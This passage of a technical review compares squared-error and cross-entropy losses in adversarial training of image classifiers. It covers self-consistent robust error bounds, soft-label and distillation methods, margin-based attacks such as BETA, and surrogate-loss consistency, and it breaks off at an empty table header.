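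The weak gradients don't come from the non-target term. Generalised cross-entropy, which Lemire Paquin and colleagues discuss, is $(1-p_t^q)/q$ for $q$ between 0 and 1. It depends only on $p_t$, and its gradient with respect to the target logit is $-p_t^q(1-p_t)$. At $p_t = 0.01$, the size of this gradient is close to 0.99 for $q$ near 0, where the loss approaches cross-entropy, but falls to 0.099 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $q = 1$. Raising $q$ therefore reduces the weight on bad mistakes without penalising concentration on one wrong class.

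Replacing cross-entropy with squared error on probabilities makes the target-logit gradient fade on bad mistakes and adds a term for how probability is spread over the wrong classes. A gain in robust accuracy could come from either change. The squared $\ell_1$ distance helps to separate them because its target-logit gradient, $-8p_t(1-p_t)^2$, also fades on bad mistakes, but the loss has no term for the spread.

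### Squared error on logits

Without the softmax, the derivatives are simpler. For the rescaled loss $k(z_t - M)^2 + \sum_{j\neq t} z_j^2$ they are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = 2k(z_t - M), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = 2z_j \quad (j \neq t)$$

With squared error on the logits, each logit has its own target, and its gradient depends on no other logit. The gradients need not sum to zero across the logits, as they do under either softmax loss, where adding a constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. The outputs still interact through the shared hidden layers of a deep network, but a linear model has no such layers. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) analyses an idealised linear classifier in which each class evolves separately under this loss. One of the scaling exponents found for cross-entropy also appears there, but through a different mechanism.

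With squared error on logits, the gradient grows in proportion to the distance from the target value, without limit, so it doesn't vanish on bad mistakes. Janocha and Czarnecki expected this linear derivative to make training fast, and on MNIST squared error on logits was among the fastest losses to train with for networks with more than one hidden layer.

With $k = 1$, the loss can be set beside cross-entropy in a form that makes the contrast plain:

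$$\mathrm{CE} = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

$$L = -2M z_t + \sum_j z_j^2 + M^2$$

Both losses combine a reward that grows linearly with the target logit and a penalty that doesn't depend on the label. In cross-entropy, once the target logit is far ahead of the others, the penalty grows almost as fast as the reward, so the loss falls slowly towards zero without reaching it. In squared error, the penalty is the sum of the squared logits, which grows faster than the reward once $z_t$ passes $M$, so any further increase raises the loss.

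In a ten-class example with the nine wrong logits at zero and $M = 1$, raising the target logit from 5 to 10 lowers cross-entropy from 0.059 to 0.0004 but raises squared error on the logits from 16 to 81. Minimizing cross-entropy therefore keeps widening the gap between the target logit and the others even when the prediction is already correct and confident. Squared error on probabilities has the same effect, but more weakly. Squared error on logits is lowest when the gap is exactly 1. At that gap, a softmax would give the target class a probability of only 0.23, so the outputs of a network trained with this loss aren't logits in the usual sense and their softmax shouldn't be read as confidence.

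In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with A Simple Baseline* (2023), the later version of Liu's paper, Liu and Satoh rewrite the rescaled squared-error loss as a penalty on the squared length of the logit vector plus a reward for the target logit. They treat the reward as playing the same role as cross-entropy, but without a softmax, and argue that the penalty is the main difference from cross-entropy. In their account, the penalty limits confidence in the target class, and overconfidence on adversarial examples leads to robust overfitting. They also compare the loss with explicit logit penalties.

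The algebra supports the claim that squared error keeps logits small, but small logits alone don't make a network more robust. Dividing every logit by ten changes no predictions, on clean or perturbed images. A better reason to expect an effect is that squared error fixes the scale of the logits. Under cross-entropy, a network that already classifies an image correctly under attack can lower its loss by scaling up all its logits, which makes it no more robust. Under squared error, the target logit has to be near $M$ and the others near zero on the perturbed image, whatever the perturbation. Once the logits are at the right scale, the network can reduce the loss further only by making its outputs vary less.

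A loss can penalise that variation directly. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, start from the curvature of cross-entropy. As a function of the logits, its matrix of second derivatives has a norm of at most 1/2, whereas squared error on logits has a constant curvature of 2 when $k = 1$. The limit on curvature gives an upper bound on the loss at a perturbed image:

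$$\mathrm{CE}(z') \le \mathrm{CE}(z) + (z'-z)^\top (p-y) + \tfrac14 \|z'-z\|^2$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the logits on the clean and perturbed images, and $p$ is the clean prediction. You and Lee keep the existing attack and minimise the right-hand side when updating the weights. They tried this in fast adversarial training, where the attack takes a single gradient step, and report better robustness and a smoother loss surface. The squared term penalises changes in the logits but not their size, so the result supports the idea that stable outputs help but doesn't show that small outputs do. You and Lee warn that the bound tends to produce larger gradients than cross-entropy. One version of their method gradually shifts back to cross-entropy during training.

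### The constants k and M

With ten classes, Hui and Belkin used unscaled squared error on the logits ($k = M = 1$). With 42 and 52 classes they raised $M$ to 15, and for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet they used $k = 15$ and $M = 30$. They took $k$ from earlier work and added $M$ because it further improved results when the number of classes was very large. They made an exception for enwik8, a text dataset with 204 classes, and left the loss unscaled. Squared error was less accurate than cross-entropy there (76.7% against 77.5%), though a single case is weak evidence.

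Squared error works less well with many classes because nearly all the targets are zero. The target for the "goldfish" logit is 1 on one ImageNet image in a thousand and 0 on the other 999, so a network that outputs zero for everything already matches almost every target. Hui and Belkin also divide the loss by the number of classes. At zero output, the unscaled gradient on the target logit is then $-2/1000$, compared with $-0.999$ for cross-entropy. Scaling with $k = 15$ and $M = 30$ changes it to $-2 \times 15 \times 30 / 1000 = -0.9$, close to cross-entropy's.

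A higher learning rate could restore the size of the gradient too, so the constants must do something else as well. Raising $k$ changes the balance between classes, because it multiplies the pull of the one goldfish image and leaves the other 999 alone. (Liu and Satoh write their loss in two ways that disagree on this point. In one, $k$ multiplies every term, which would only change the scale. The other matches Hui and Belkin.)

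The effect of $M$ is harder to see, since a network can meet a target 30 times larger by making its last-layer weights 30 times larger. In *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) fixed the last layer so that the classes' weight vectors had equal lengths and were as far apart as possible. They then plotted the loss for one image against the length of its feature vector and that vector's angle to the target class's weight vector. Unscaled squared error was steep in length and nearly flat in angle, so gradient descent would mostly change the length, although only the angle affects the predicted class. Cross-entropy was steeper in angle over a large region, and squared error with a large $M$ looked similar to it.

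Zhou and colleagues found that raising either constant while holding the other fixed improved both training and test performance on a smaller version of ImageNet. They acknowledge that the plots rest on "extravagant simplifications", since they use two numbers to represent a very high-dimensional problem. Even with rescaling, Hui and Belkin needed more epochs with squared error than with cross-entropy on their 1,000-class tasks.

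For adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with millions of extra generated images, Liu and Satoh chose different values, $k = 2$ and $M = 1$. Clean accuracy rose with $k$, robust accuracy was best at $k = 2$, and raising $M$ from 1 to 2 lowered both. The usual reason for rescaling, a large number of classes, doesn't apply here because CIFAR-10 has only ten.

Liu and Satoh also found that the network would not train with the rescaled loss under the standard settings, which start at a learning rate of 0.1 and divide it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. They attributed the failure to exploding gradients, and training worked when they started at 0.001 instead.

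A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the target logit is a weight vector times a feature vector $h$, and gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ updates only those weights, on one image. Each step multiplies the distance $z_t - M$ by $1 - 2\eta k\|h\|^2$. If $\eta k \|h\|^2$ exceeds 1, each step overshoots $M$ and lands farther away than it started, which makes the next gradient larger, and the logit diverges. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $k = 1$, this happens when $\|h\|^2$ exceeds 10. A ResNet-18, the network that Liu and Satoh used, typically has 512 features, so $\|h\|^2$ passes 10 once their root-mean-square value exceeds 0.14. At a learning rate of 0.001, the root-mean-square value would have to exceed 1.4. Cross-entropy can overshoot too, but its gradient on any logit never exceeds 1, so one overshoot doesn't lead to ever larger ones.

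The rescaled loss can still train at a high learning rate. It trains under Liu and Satoh's preferred schedule, which rises from zero to 0.2 and falls back again, even though the peak is twice the rate that had failed. This suggests that the problem lies in the early steps, when the outputs are still far from their targets. Their results under the standard schedule compare cross-entropy at one learning rate with the rescaled loss at a rate 100 times lower, so both the loss and the learning rate differ.

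Hui and Belkin reported the opposite, that squared error needs a higher learning rate than cross-entropy. The two findings are compatible because only Hui and Belkin's formula divides the loss by the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the same nominal learning rate therefore gives steps ten times larger in Liu and Satoh's version.

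## Distance-based losses and labels that should change with the input

One reason Pang and colleagues give for replacing cross-entropy is that adversarial training moves an image from $x$ to $x'$ but keeps the label of $x$, although the true class probabilities at $x'$ may be different. For example, an ambiguous picture might be a cat with probability 0.9 before the perturbation and only 0.6 after it, but training would still push the network's output toward 0.9.

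Let $q(x)$ be the true class probabilities at $x$, $p(x)$ the network's prediction, $B(x)$ the set of images the attacker can reach from $x$, and $D$ some measure of the difference between two distributions. Standard adversarial training minimises the robust error

$$R = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} D\big(q(x),\, p(x')\big)\Big]$$

The attacker chooses where the network makes its prediction, but the target stays at $q(x)$. This pushes the network towards giving one prediction throughout $B(x)$, a bias that Pang and colleagues call local invariance. They propose a self-consistent robust error (SCORE) that takes both distributions at the same point:

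$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} D\big(q(x'),\, p(x')\big)\Big]$$

Under SCORE, the prediction should follow the true probabilities as the input changes, a property called local equivariance. A network that outputs the true probabilities everywhere has $S = 0$, the lowest possible value. This network usually doesn't have the lowest $R$, so some other network is more robust by the standard definition.

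### A two-point example

Suppose inputs are points on a line, and only $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ occur, each half the time. The attacker can move either point to the other. There are two classes, and the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 at $x = 0$ and 0.6 at $x = 1$.

Suppose a network outputs exactly these probabilities, and let $D$ be KL divergence. From $x = 0$ the attacker moves to $x = 1$, where the prediction of 0.6 has a divergence of 0.226 from the target of 0.9. From $x = 1$ the attacker moves to $x = 0$, where the prediction of 0.9 has a divergence of 0.311 from the target of 0.6. The robust error is the average, 0.269. A network that outputs 0.75 at both points has a robust error of 0.063. No network does better, because the attacker can reach both points from either input, and the single prediction with the lowest average divergence from 0.9 and 0.6 is their mean. SCORE ranks the two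 networks in the opposite order, with an error of 0 for the first and 0.072 for the second.

Pang and colleagues ran a larger version of this with a small neural network, using one input dimension, two classes and 60,000 training samples. They put the true probabilities directly into the loss. Even with that much data, the network trained on $R$ did not converge to the true probabilities, while the one trained on SCORE did, except for a small gap that they attributed to its limited capacity.

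In the two-point example, though, both networks answer "cat" at both points, so their robust accuracy is identical. Pang and colleagues make a similar assumption in general, that the probabilities may change within $B(x)$ but the most likely class does not. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) imposes the same condition by counting a perturbation as adversarial only if the true label stays the same. The condition lets Pang and colleagues keep robust accuracy as their test, but it weakens their argument. If several distributions share a most likely class, so does their average, so flattening the predictions in this way doesn't by itself reduce accuracy. It could do so only indirectly, for instance because a network of limited size can't fit a flat region next to a steep one. Pang and colleagues call the mismatch "one of the essential reasons" for the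 trade-off between robust and clean accuracy, and they accept that too little training data can cause a trade-off even under SCORE.

### Bounding an error that nobody can compute

Attacking SCORE requires knowing how the true probabilities change with the pixels, and no dataset contains that information. Pang and colleagues first tried to estimate it. The gradient of $\log q_y(x)$ with respect to the image equals the gradient of the log density of class-$y$ images minus that of all images. Statisticians call these log-density gradients scores, hence the acronym, and score matching trains a network to estimate them. The estimates were too noisy to train a classifier with, so Pang and colleagues dropped the approach.

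Their alternative needs only that $D$ be a distance in the mathematical sense, symmetric and subject to the triangle inequality. For any $x'$ in $B(x)$,

$$D\big(q(x'), p(x')\big) \le D\big(q(x'), q(x)\big) + D\big(q(x), p(x')\big)$$

Taking the worst $x'$ separately for each term on the right can only make the right side larger. Averaging over $x$ then gives $S \le C + R$, where

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} D\big(q(x),\, q(x')\big)\Big]$$

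The constant $C$ doesn't depend on the network. It measures how far the true probabilities change within the attacker's reach. Using the triangle inequality along the other two sides gives $R \le S + C$ and $C \le S + R$, and the three results combine into their Theorem 1:

$$|R - C| \le S \le R + C$$

The two-point example has $C = 0.6$ under the $\ell_1$ distance. The table gives both errors for three networks.

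| Predicted probability of "cat" at $x=0$ and $x=1$ | Robust error $R$ | SCORE $S$ | Range for $S$ allowed by the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (the truth) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 to 1.2 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 to 1.1 |

The reason to train on $R$ is that lowering it lowers the upper bound on $S$. But that bound never falls below $C$, and as $R$ approaches zero, both bounds on $S$ approach $C$. Going from the truthful network to the flat one halves $R$ but raises $S$ from 0 to 0.3. In a toy problem from Pang and colleagues, where $C$ is about 0.12 under the $\ell_2$ distance, $S$ fell for roughly the first 100 training steps and began to rise once $R$ dropped below $C$. They offer this as an explanation of robust overfitting.

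Switching to a distance guarantees that the flawed objective stays within $C$ of the better one, but it doesn't fix the definition. Training still compares $p(x')$ with $q(x)$, and the true probabilities still aren't optimal.

The usefulness of that guarantee depends on $C$, which nobody knows how to compute for real images. If a shift of 8/255 barely changes an image's true class probabilities, $C$ is small, $R$ and $S$ are nearly the same, and the standard definition had little wrong with it. If the shift changes those probabilities a lot, the standard definition is badly wrong, but the bound is too loose to help. Pang and colleagues also point out that SCORE makes sense for any $B(x)$, including large sets of images with a similar meaning, because it doesn't require a constant prediction. This flexibility doesn't extend to the loss that a trainer can minimise, since $C$ grows with $B(x)$.

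### How squared error gets in

Squared error violates the triangle inequality, so it is not a distance and Theorem 1 doesn't cover it. For example, the squared error between the predictions (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 2, but the squared errors between each of them and (0.5, 0.5) are 0.5, which add up to only 1. In experiments by Pang and colleagues, the distances that the theorem does cover performed worse than KL divergence, which they attribute to how slowly distances grow.

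Their Theorem 2 extends the bound to any increasing convex function $\phi$ of a distance. Because $\phi$ is increasing, the $x'$ that maximises $D$ also maximises $\phi(D)$, so the attack doesn't change. Because $\phi$ is convex, Jensen's inequality says that $\phi$ of an average is at most the average of $\phi$. Theorem 1 already implies that $|S - C| \le R$, so

$$|S - C| \le \phi^{-1}\big(R_\phi\big)$$

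where $R_\phi$ is the robust error with $\phi(D)$ as the loss. Squared error is the $\ell_2$ distance with $\phi(u) = u^2$, which puts a square root on the right. Jensen–Shannon divergence qualifies too, because its square root is a distance.

In the two-point example, $C$ under the $\ell_2$ distance is 0.424. The truthful network has a robust squared error of 0.18, whose square root is also 0.424, and $S = 0$. The flat network has a robust squared error of 0.045, whose square root is 0.212, and $S = 0.212$. The bound holds with equality for both networks. It also shows that low squared error under attack guarantees that $S$ is close to $C$, but not that $S$ is close to zero.

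A third theorem shows that, for any distance and any $\beta \ge 1$, the TRADES objective lies between $R$ and $(1 + 2\beta)R$. Pang and colleagues call the two objectives equivalent, but only in the sense that each bounds the other up to a constant factor, which is 13 at the usual $\beta = 6$. The objectives can still differ sharply in how much they penalise the true probabilities. With the $\ell_1$ distance in the two-point example, the truthful network scores 0.6 on $R$ and the flat one 0.3, while on TRADES with $\beta = 6$ they score 3.6 and 0.3. The TRADES penalty is purely a local invariance penalty, since it applies to any change in the prediction, even one that matches a change in the true probabilities.

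### KL divergence has a bound too

The theorems would favour squared error over cross-entropy if cross-entropy had no comparable guarantee. It has one. Pinsker's inequality states that

$$\tfrac12 \|P - Q\|_1^2 \le \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

Combining this with Theorem 2, for the squared $\ell_1$ distance, gives

$$\big|S_{\ell_1} - C_{\ell_1}\big| \le \sqrt{2 R_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Pang and colleagues derive this bound and use it to explain how ordinary adversarial training behaves. In the two-point example, the right side is 0.733 for the truthful network and 0.356 for the flat one, while the actual gaps are 0.6 and 0.3. The bound is slightly looser than the one for a squared distance.

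KL divergence also bounds the quantity that squared error bounds, because it is never smaller than squared error. The entries of $P - Q$ sum to zero, so the positive entries and the absolute values of the negative entries each add up to half the $\ell_1$ distance. Within each group, the sum of squares is at most the square of the sum. Squared error is therefore at most $\tfrac12\|P-Q\|_1^2$, which is at most the KL divergence by Pinsker's inequality. Any network with a low robust KL error thus has a robust squared error at least as low. The reverse does not hold, because squared error never exceeds 2 while KL divergence is unbounded. Squared error gives the tighter bound on the $\ell_2$ version of SCORE, but that is a weak reason to expect a better network.

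In the two-point example, minimising the robust squared error also gives the wrong answer of 0.75 at both points, because the mean minimises average squared error as well as average KL divergence.

The theorems also do not depend on how probability is spread over the wrong classes. They apply equally to the $\ell_1$ distance and its square, which that spread does not affect when the label is one-hot.

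### What one-hot labels do to the argument

The bounds compare predictions with $q(x)$, but a trainer has only one-hot labels. The triangle inequality extends the bounds to these labels by adding a second constant, the average distance between $q(x)$ and a label drawn from it. In the two-point example with the $\ell_1$ distance, this constant is 0.66, which is larger than $C$. The lowest robust error any network can reach on the drawn labels is 0.5, so the smallest upper bound on SCORE is $0.5 + 0.6 + 0.66 = 1.76$, compared with a maximum possible $\ell_1$ distance of 2. The second constant is much smaller for images whose label is almost certain.

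Drawing the label also changes the attack. In the formula for $R$, the attacker picks one $x'$ for each $x$, regardless of the label. In real training, the attack starts after the label is known, so different labels can lead to different $x'$ and the two objectives can differ. Pang and colleagues treat them as the same because summing over labels and taking gradients can happen in either order, but this argument assumes a shared $x'$. With the truthful network and an image at $x = 0$, an attack on the label "cat" moves to $x = 1$, where the network gives "cat" its lowest probability, while an attack on the label "dog" stays at $x = 0$, where "dog" has its lowest probability.

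In the example, this raises the truthful network's cross-entropy under attack from 0.768 to 0.959, while the flat network's stays at 0.562. So real training with one-hot labels penalises the true probabilities more than $R$ does, which if anything strengthens the original complaint.

It is also unclear what $q(x')$ means. Cameras don't produce images with adversarial noise, so the data don't determine the class probabilities of such an image. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* handles this by not requiring a classifier to label anything outside the domain of valid inputs. SCORE, however, needs a true distribution at every point of $B(x)$. One could define it as the distribution of human annotators' answers, but if people can't see the perturbation, their answers should hardly change, and $C$ would then be close to zero.

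### Changing the label instead of the loss

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) had already made the same objection to copying an image's label to its perturbed version in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, but they drew a different conclusion. In their example, an image's label is certain before the attack, but afterwards the true probabilities are 0.9 for the labelled class and 0.1 shared among the rest. If annotators relabelled many such perturbed images, a tenth of the labels would name another class, so copying the old label amounts to at least 10% label noise.

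They also prove a lower bound on how far an attack shifts the true probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(q(x), q(x')\big) \ge \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\big(1 - q_y(x)\big)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

The total variation distance (TV) is half the $\ell_1$ distance, so where this bound applies, it also gives a lower bound on $C$. $L$ is the steepest rate at which the labelled class's true probability $q_y$ changes near $x$, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvature of $q_y$. The result requires $\sigma_m > 0$, so $q_y$ must curve upwards in every direction. That is hard to believe for a clear image, where $q_y$ is near its maximum and should curve downwards. The factor $1 - q_y(x)$ also makes the bound uninformative when the label is certain, as in the paper's own example. At best, the proof supports a shift for ambiguous images.

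Their remedy keeps cross-entropy but replaces the label. They first train a network adversarially in the usual way. They then train a second network on labels that mix the one-hot label with the first network's temperature-softened prediction at $x'$, which gets most of the weight. They choose the temperature and mixing weight that minimise cross-entropy on perturbed validation images. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint from 47.35% to 49.05%. Pang and colleagues report a somewhat smaller gain, about one point, for squared error with a similar network.

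Distillation trains a student network using a trained teacher network's predictions as labels. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) writes the adversarial form as a weighted sum of ordinary cross-entropy and the KL divergence between student and teacher, both evaluated at $x + \delta$. The KL term has the structure of SCORE, with the teacher in place of the true distribution. It also removes the obstacle that stopped Pang and colleagues, because a program can differentiate the teacher network's predictions with respect to the pixels.

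*Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) goes furthest in this direction. Earlier methods generally held the teacher's supervision fixed during the attack, whereas its method, AdaAD, includes the teacher in the attack. According to *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge* (2024), the attack then takes account of discrepancies between the teacher's and the student's predictions. An attack that looks for the image where these predictions differ most is SCORE's inner maximisation with the teacher's prediction in place of $q$.

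In *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021) argue that a teacher's predictions may be wrong on perturbations made against a student, because the teacher was trained on perturbations made against itself. Their method relies fully on the teacher only where the teacher performs well on the perturbed image. Elsewhere, it relies partly or wholly on the student's own predictions.

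More recent results are more favourable to teachers. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) tested teachers on CIFAR-10 training images perturbed to fool a student. One teacher picked the labelled class 97.06% of the time even on the fifth of the images where it was least certain. But training images are easier than new ones, and the figure covers only the teacher's top class. Local equivariance concerns all the probabilities, and a teacher can pick the right class at every $x'$ and still get the other probabilities wrong. The teacher has usually been through standard adversarial training itself, so its predictions may already be flatter than the true probabilities.

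Setting the label by a rule takes fewer resources. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) describes a method that picks points from a region between the initial and final adversarial examples and gives each a soft label based on its distance from the original image. This label changes with the input, but distance alone can't show whether the perturbation made a cat look more like a dog or more like a truck.

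### Matching slopes

For small perturbations, the difference between invariance and equivariance comes down to slopes. Pang and colleagues show that if the network underrates the most likely class and overrates every other, then under the $\ell_1$ distance

$$S \approx S_{\text{clean}} + 2\epsilon\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\|\nabla_x q_t(x) - \nabla_x p_t(x)\|\big]$$

where $S_{\text{clean}}$ is the error without an attack, $t$ is the most likely class, and the norm is the one dual to the attacker's (for an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the sum of absolute values). Local invariance asks for $\nabla_x p_t$ to be zero. Local equivariance asks for it to match the slope of the true probability.

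*Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) takes a similar approach but uses a teacher's slopes instead of the true ones. It relies on the finding that adversarially trained networks are nearly linear over the range of the attack, whereas networks keep getting less linear during ordinary training. Because of this near-linearity, the method can match the student's input gradients to the teacher's without computing the gradients directly. Computing them directly was ineffective in the paper's analysis.

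Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, agree that a one-hot label is wrong for a perturbed image, but they propose a single soft label for the whole of $B(x)$ instead of one that varies within it. They compared the outputs of robust and ordinary networks on clean and attacked images and found that a robust network's output distribution changes little, even when the attack succeeds. Their label mixes the one-hot vector with a prediction on the clean image, made using a running average of the network's weights, so it doesn't depend on $x'$. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this label raised robust accuracy at the best checkpoint from 48.81% to 50.38%.

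The observation about robust networks is weak evidence for invariance, because standard adversarial training rewards stable outputs whether or not the true probabilities are stable. The accuracy result is stronger evidence. Accuracy rose 1.57 points with a soft label fixed at $x$ and 1.70 points with the label that Dong and colleagues moved to $x'$. The two experiments got their soft labels from different sources, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of moving the label, but most of the benefit may come from the label being soft and little from its changing with the input.

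## The loss the attacker maximises, in training and in testing

An attacker wants a perturbed image that the network misclassifies, but PGD searches only for one with a high loss. With more than two classes, these can be different images, whether the loss is cross-entropy or squared error. This mismatch gives the network weaker adversarial images to learn from during training and can make a fragile network look robust in testing.

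### High loss without an error

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give an example with ten classes, in which the attacker can turn one image into either of two perturbed versions. On the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. On the second, it gives the correct class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51. The network misclassifies only the second version, but cross-entropy is higher on the first, at 2.207 compared with 0.713. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first version and misses the adversarial example.

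Squared error on probabilities has the same fault: it is 0.880 on the first image and 0.520 on the second. As both predictions approach a tie, squared error tends to $1 - 1/K$ on the near-uniform prediction and to 1/2 on the narrow mistake, so it ranks the two images in the wrong order for any $K$ above two. With two classes the problem disappears, because both losses rise as $p_t$ falls and the network is wrong whenever $p_t$ is below 1/2. The reachable image with the highest loss is then misclassified if any reachable image is.

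The fault is less severe for squared error. A correct prediction must give the target class at least $1/K$, so its cross-entropy can't exceed $\log K$, or 2.303 for ten classes, and its squared error can't exceed $1 - 1/K$, or 0.9. A loss above its limit therefore means the prediction is wrong. If one wrong class holds all the non-target probability, squared error exceeds its limit once $p_t$ falls below 0.33, but cross-entropy does so only once $p_t$ falls below 0.1. A perturbed image with the prediction (0.3, 0.7, 0, …) has a squared error of 0.98, so a perfect attack on squared error would always find an error on that input. Its cross-entropy is only 1.204, which is still lower than that of the near-uniform correct prediction.

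Real attacks follow gradients and don't find exact maxima, so the direction of each step matters too. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{j \neq t} p_j\, \nabla_x (z_j - z_t)$$

Each step of an attack on cross-entropy raises a weighted average of the differences between the wrong classes' logits and the target class's logit, with each wrong class weighted by its probability. For squared error, the weight on wrong class $j$ is $2p_j\,(p_j + p_t - \sum_k p_k^2)$, where $p_j$ is its probability and $p_t$ is the target's. If the network predicts (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) and the first class is the target, cross-entropy weights the two wrong classes 4 to 1 and squared error weights them about 6 to 1. The attack on squared error therefore concentrates more on the most probable wrong class, which is usually the easiest to reach.

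Squared error has a numerical weakness that works against this advantage. On a confident correct prediction, its gradient is roughly proportional to the square of cross-entropy's. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient matters only when it is too small for the computer to represent. Squared error reaches that point at about half the logit gap that cross-entropy does.

The example shows that an attack on cross-entropy can fail, but not how often. Robey and colleagues provide some evidence from a network they trained with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10. Its best checkpoint had 45.91% accuracy under forty steps of PGD and 43.64% under ten steps of an attack on logit differences. The comparison is not quite fair, because the second attack runs once for each wrong class and so takes more steps in total. Still, the gap of about two points is as large as many of the gains reported for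 new training losses.

### Margin losses

The attack on logit differences uses a margin loss. For each wrong class $j$, define

$$M_j(x') = z_j(x') - z_t(x')$$

$M_j$ is positive exactly when class $j$ scores higher than the target class. Robey and colleagues prove that if an attacker maximises $M_j$ over both the wrong classes and the allowed perturbations, a positive maximum gives an adversarial example, and a maximum of zero or less means that none exists. Unlike the count of errors, each $M_j$ has a usable gradient almost everywhere. The guarantee still depends on finding the true maximum, which no practical attack is certain to find for a deep network.

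The BETA attack keeps a separate perturbation for each wrong class, nine in all on CIFAR-10. It repeatedly updates each one with a standard optimiser to raise its own margin $M_j$, and clips it to the perturbation limit. Finally, it returns the perturbation with the largest margin. The computation grows with the number of classes, so a full run on CIFAR-100 needs 99 perturbations per image.

BETA was tested on nine strong CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. With 30 steps and one start, it left the networks' accuracy 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did. AutoAttack's own targeted margin attack, also limited to 30 steps, did as well as BETA or slightly better on every network. Using a margin loss therefore seems to matter more than the details of BETA.

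The loss in AutoAttack's margin attack is a difference between two logits divided by a difference between large logits, so multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change it. This is useful when comparing networks whose training losses produce logits of very different sizes.

A trainer can use a margin loss for the attack and a different loss for the update. Robey and colleagues argue that this is correct. The defender should minimise an upper bound on the classification error, because pushing down the bound pushes down the error. An attacker who raises an upper bound may not raise the error, since the bound can rise while the error stays at zero. They keep cross-entropy for the update, but their argument also allows squared error. A wrong prediction has a cross-entropy of at least $\log 2$ and a squared error of at least 1/2, so dividing the first by $\log 2$ or doubling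 the second gives an upper bound on the classification error.

In standard adversarial training, Danskin's theorem lets the update treat the perturbed image as fixed because that image maximises the same loss that the update reduces. When the attack maximises a margin instead, changing the weights also moves the attacked image in a way that affects the update's loss. Training with BETA ignores this effect, so its updates lack even the approximate justification that standard adversarial training has.

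Training with BETA instead of PGD made little difference to the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at its best checkpoint. Against AutoAttack's self-tuning version of PGD, robust accuracy was 44.36% after training with ten-step PGD and 44.32% after training with ten-step BETA. Clean accuracy was 83.71% with PGD and 85.37% with BETA. With 20 steps, BETA training reached 45.27% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy fell to 82.11%. The difference in robust accuracy between the ten-step methods was larger at the final checkpoint, where PGD training gave 42.62% and BETA training gave 44.12%.

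TRADES has a version of the same problem, because the largest change in the prediction may not change the top class. Suppose the clean prediction is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), with the target class first. Moving it to (0.5, 0.49, 0.01) gives a KL divergence of 0.287 and no error. Moving it to (0.48, 0.5, 0.02) gives an error but a KL divergence of only 0.242. The attack selects the first because KL divergence grows quickly as the third class's probability approaches zero. Squared error ranks this pair correctly, at 0.132 and 0.145, but would rank some other pairs incorrectly.

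### Does a perfect minimiser have the lowest error?

A network's adversarial error is the share of images that some allowed perturbation makes it misclassify. Even if a trainer could find the exact worst perturbations and minimise the resulting loss perfectly, with unlimited data, the trained network might still have a higher adversarial error than another network of the same type. This can't happen if the surrogate loss is $\mathcal{H}$-consistent for the set of models $\mathcal{H}$, which means that the adversarial error approaches its minimum over $\mathcal{H}$ whenever the loss does.

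Many convex losses are consistent in ordinary classification with unrestricted models, but *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2023) points out that cross-entropy is not consistent in the adversarial setting. The paper relies on an earlier result that no convex loss is $\mathcal{H}$-consistent in general when an attacker maximises it over perturbations, even with two classes.

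A short argument shows why. With two classes, write the loss as $\Phi(yh)$, where $h$ is the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog" and $y$ is $+1$ for a cat and $-1$ for a dog. Take an image that is equally likely to be either. Whatever the score at some perturbed image $x'$, the attacker can force a total loss over the two labels of at least $\Phi(h(x')) + \Phi(-h(x'))$. If

$$\Phi(s) + \Phi(-s) \ge 2\Phi(0) \quad \text{for every } s$$

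then no network has a lower worst-case loss than one that gives a score of zero everywhere in the attacker's reach. But a score near zero is the easiest to flip. If it is slightly positive in some places and slightly negative in others, the attacker can cause an error whichever label is correct.

The table compares three networks on such an image. Its last column shows the $\rho$-margin loss, which is 1 for any score of zero or less, falls linearly to 0 as the score rises to $\rho$, and is 0 for all higher scores.

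| Probability of "cat" within the attacker's reach | Adversarial error | Cross-entropy | Squared error on probabilities | $\rho$-margin loss, $\rho = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
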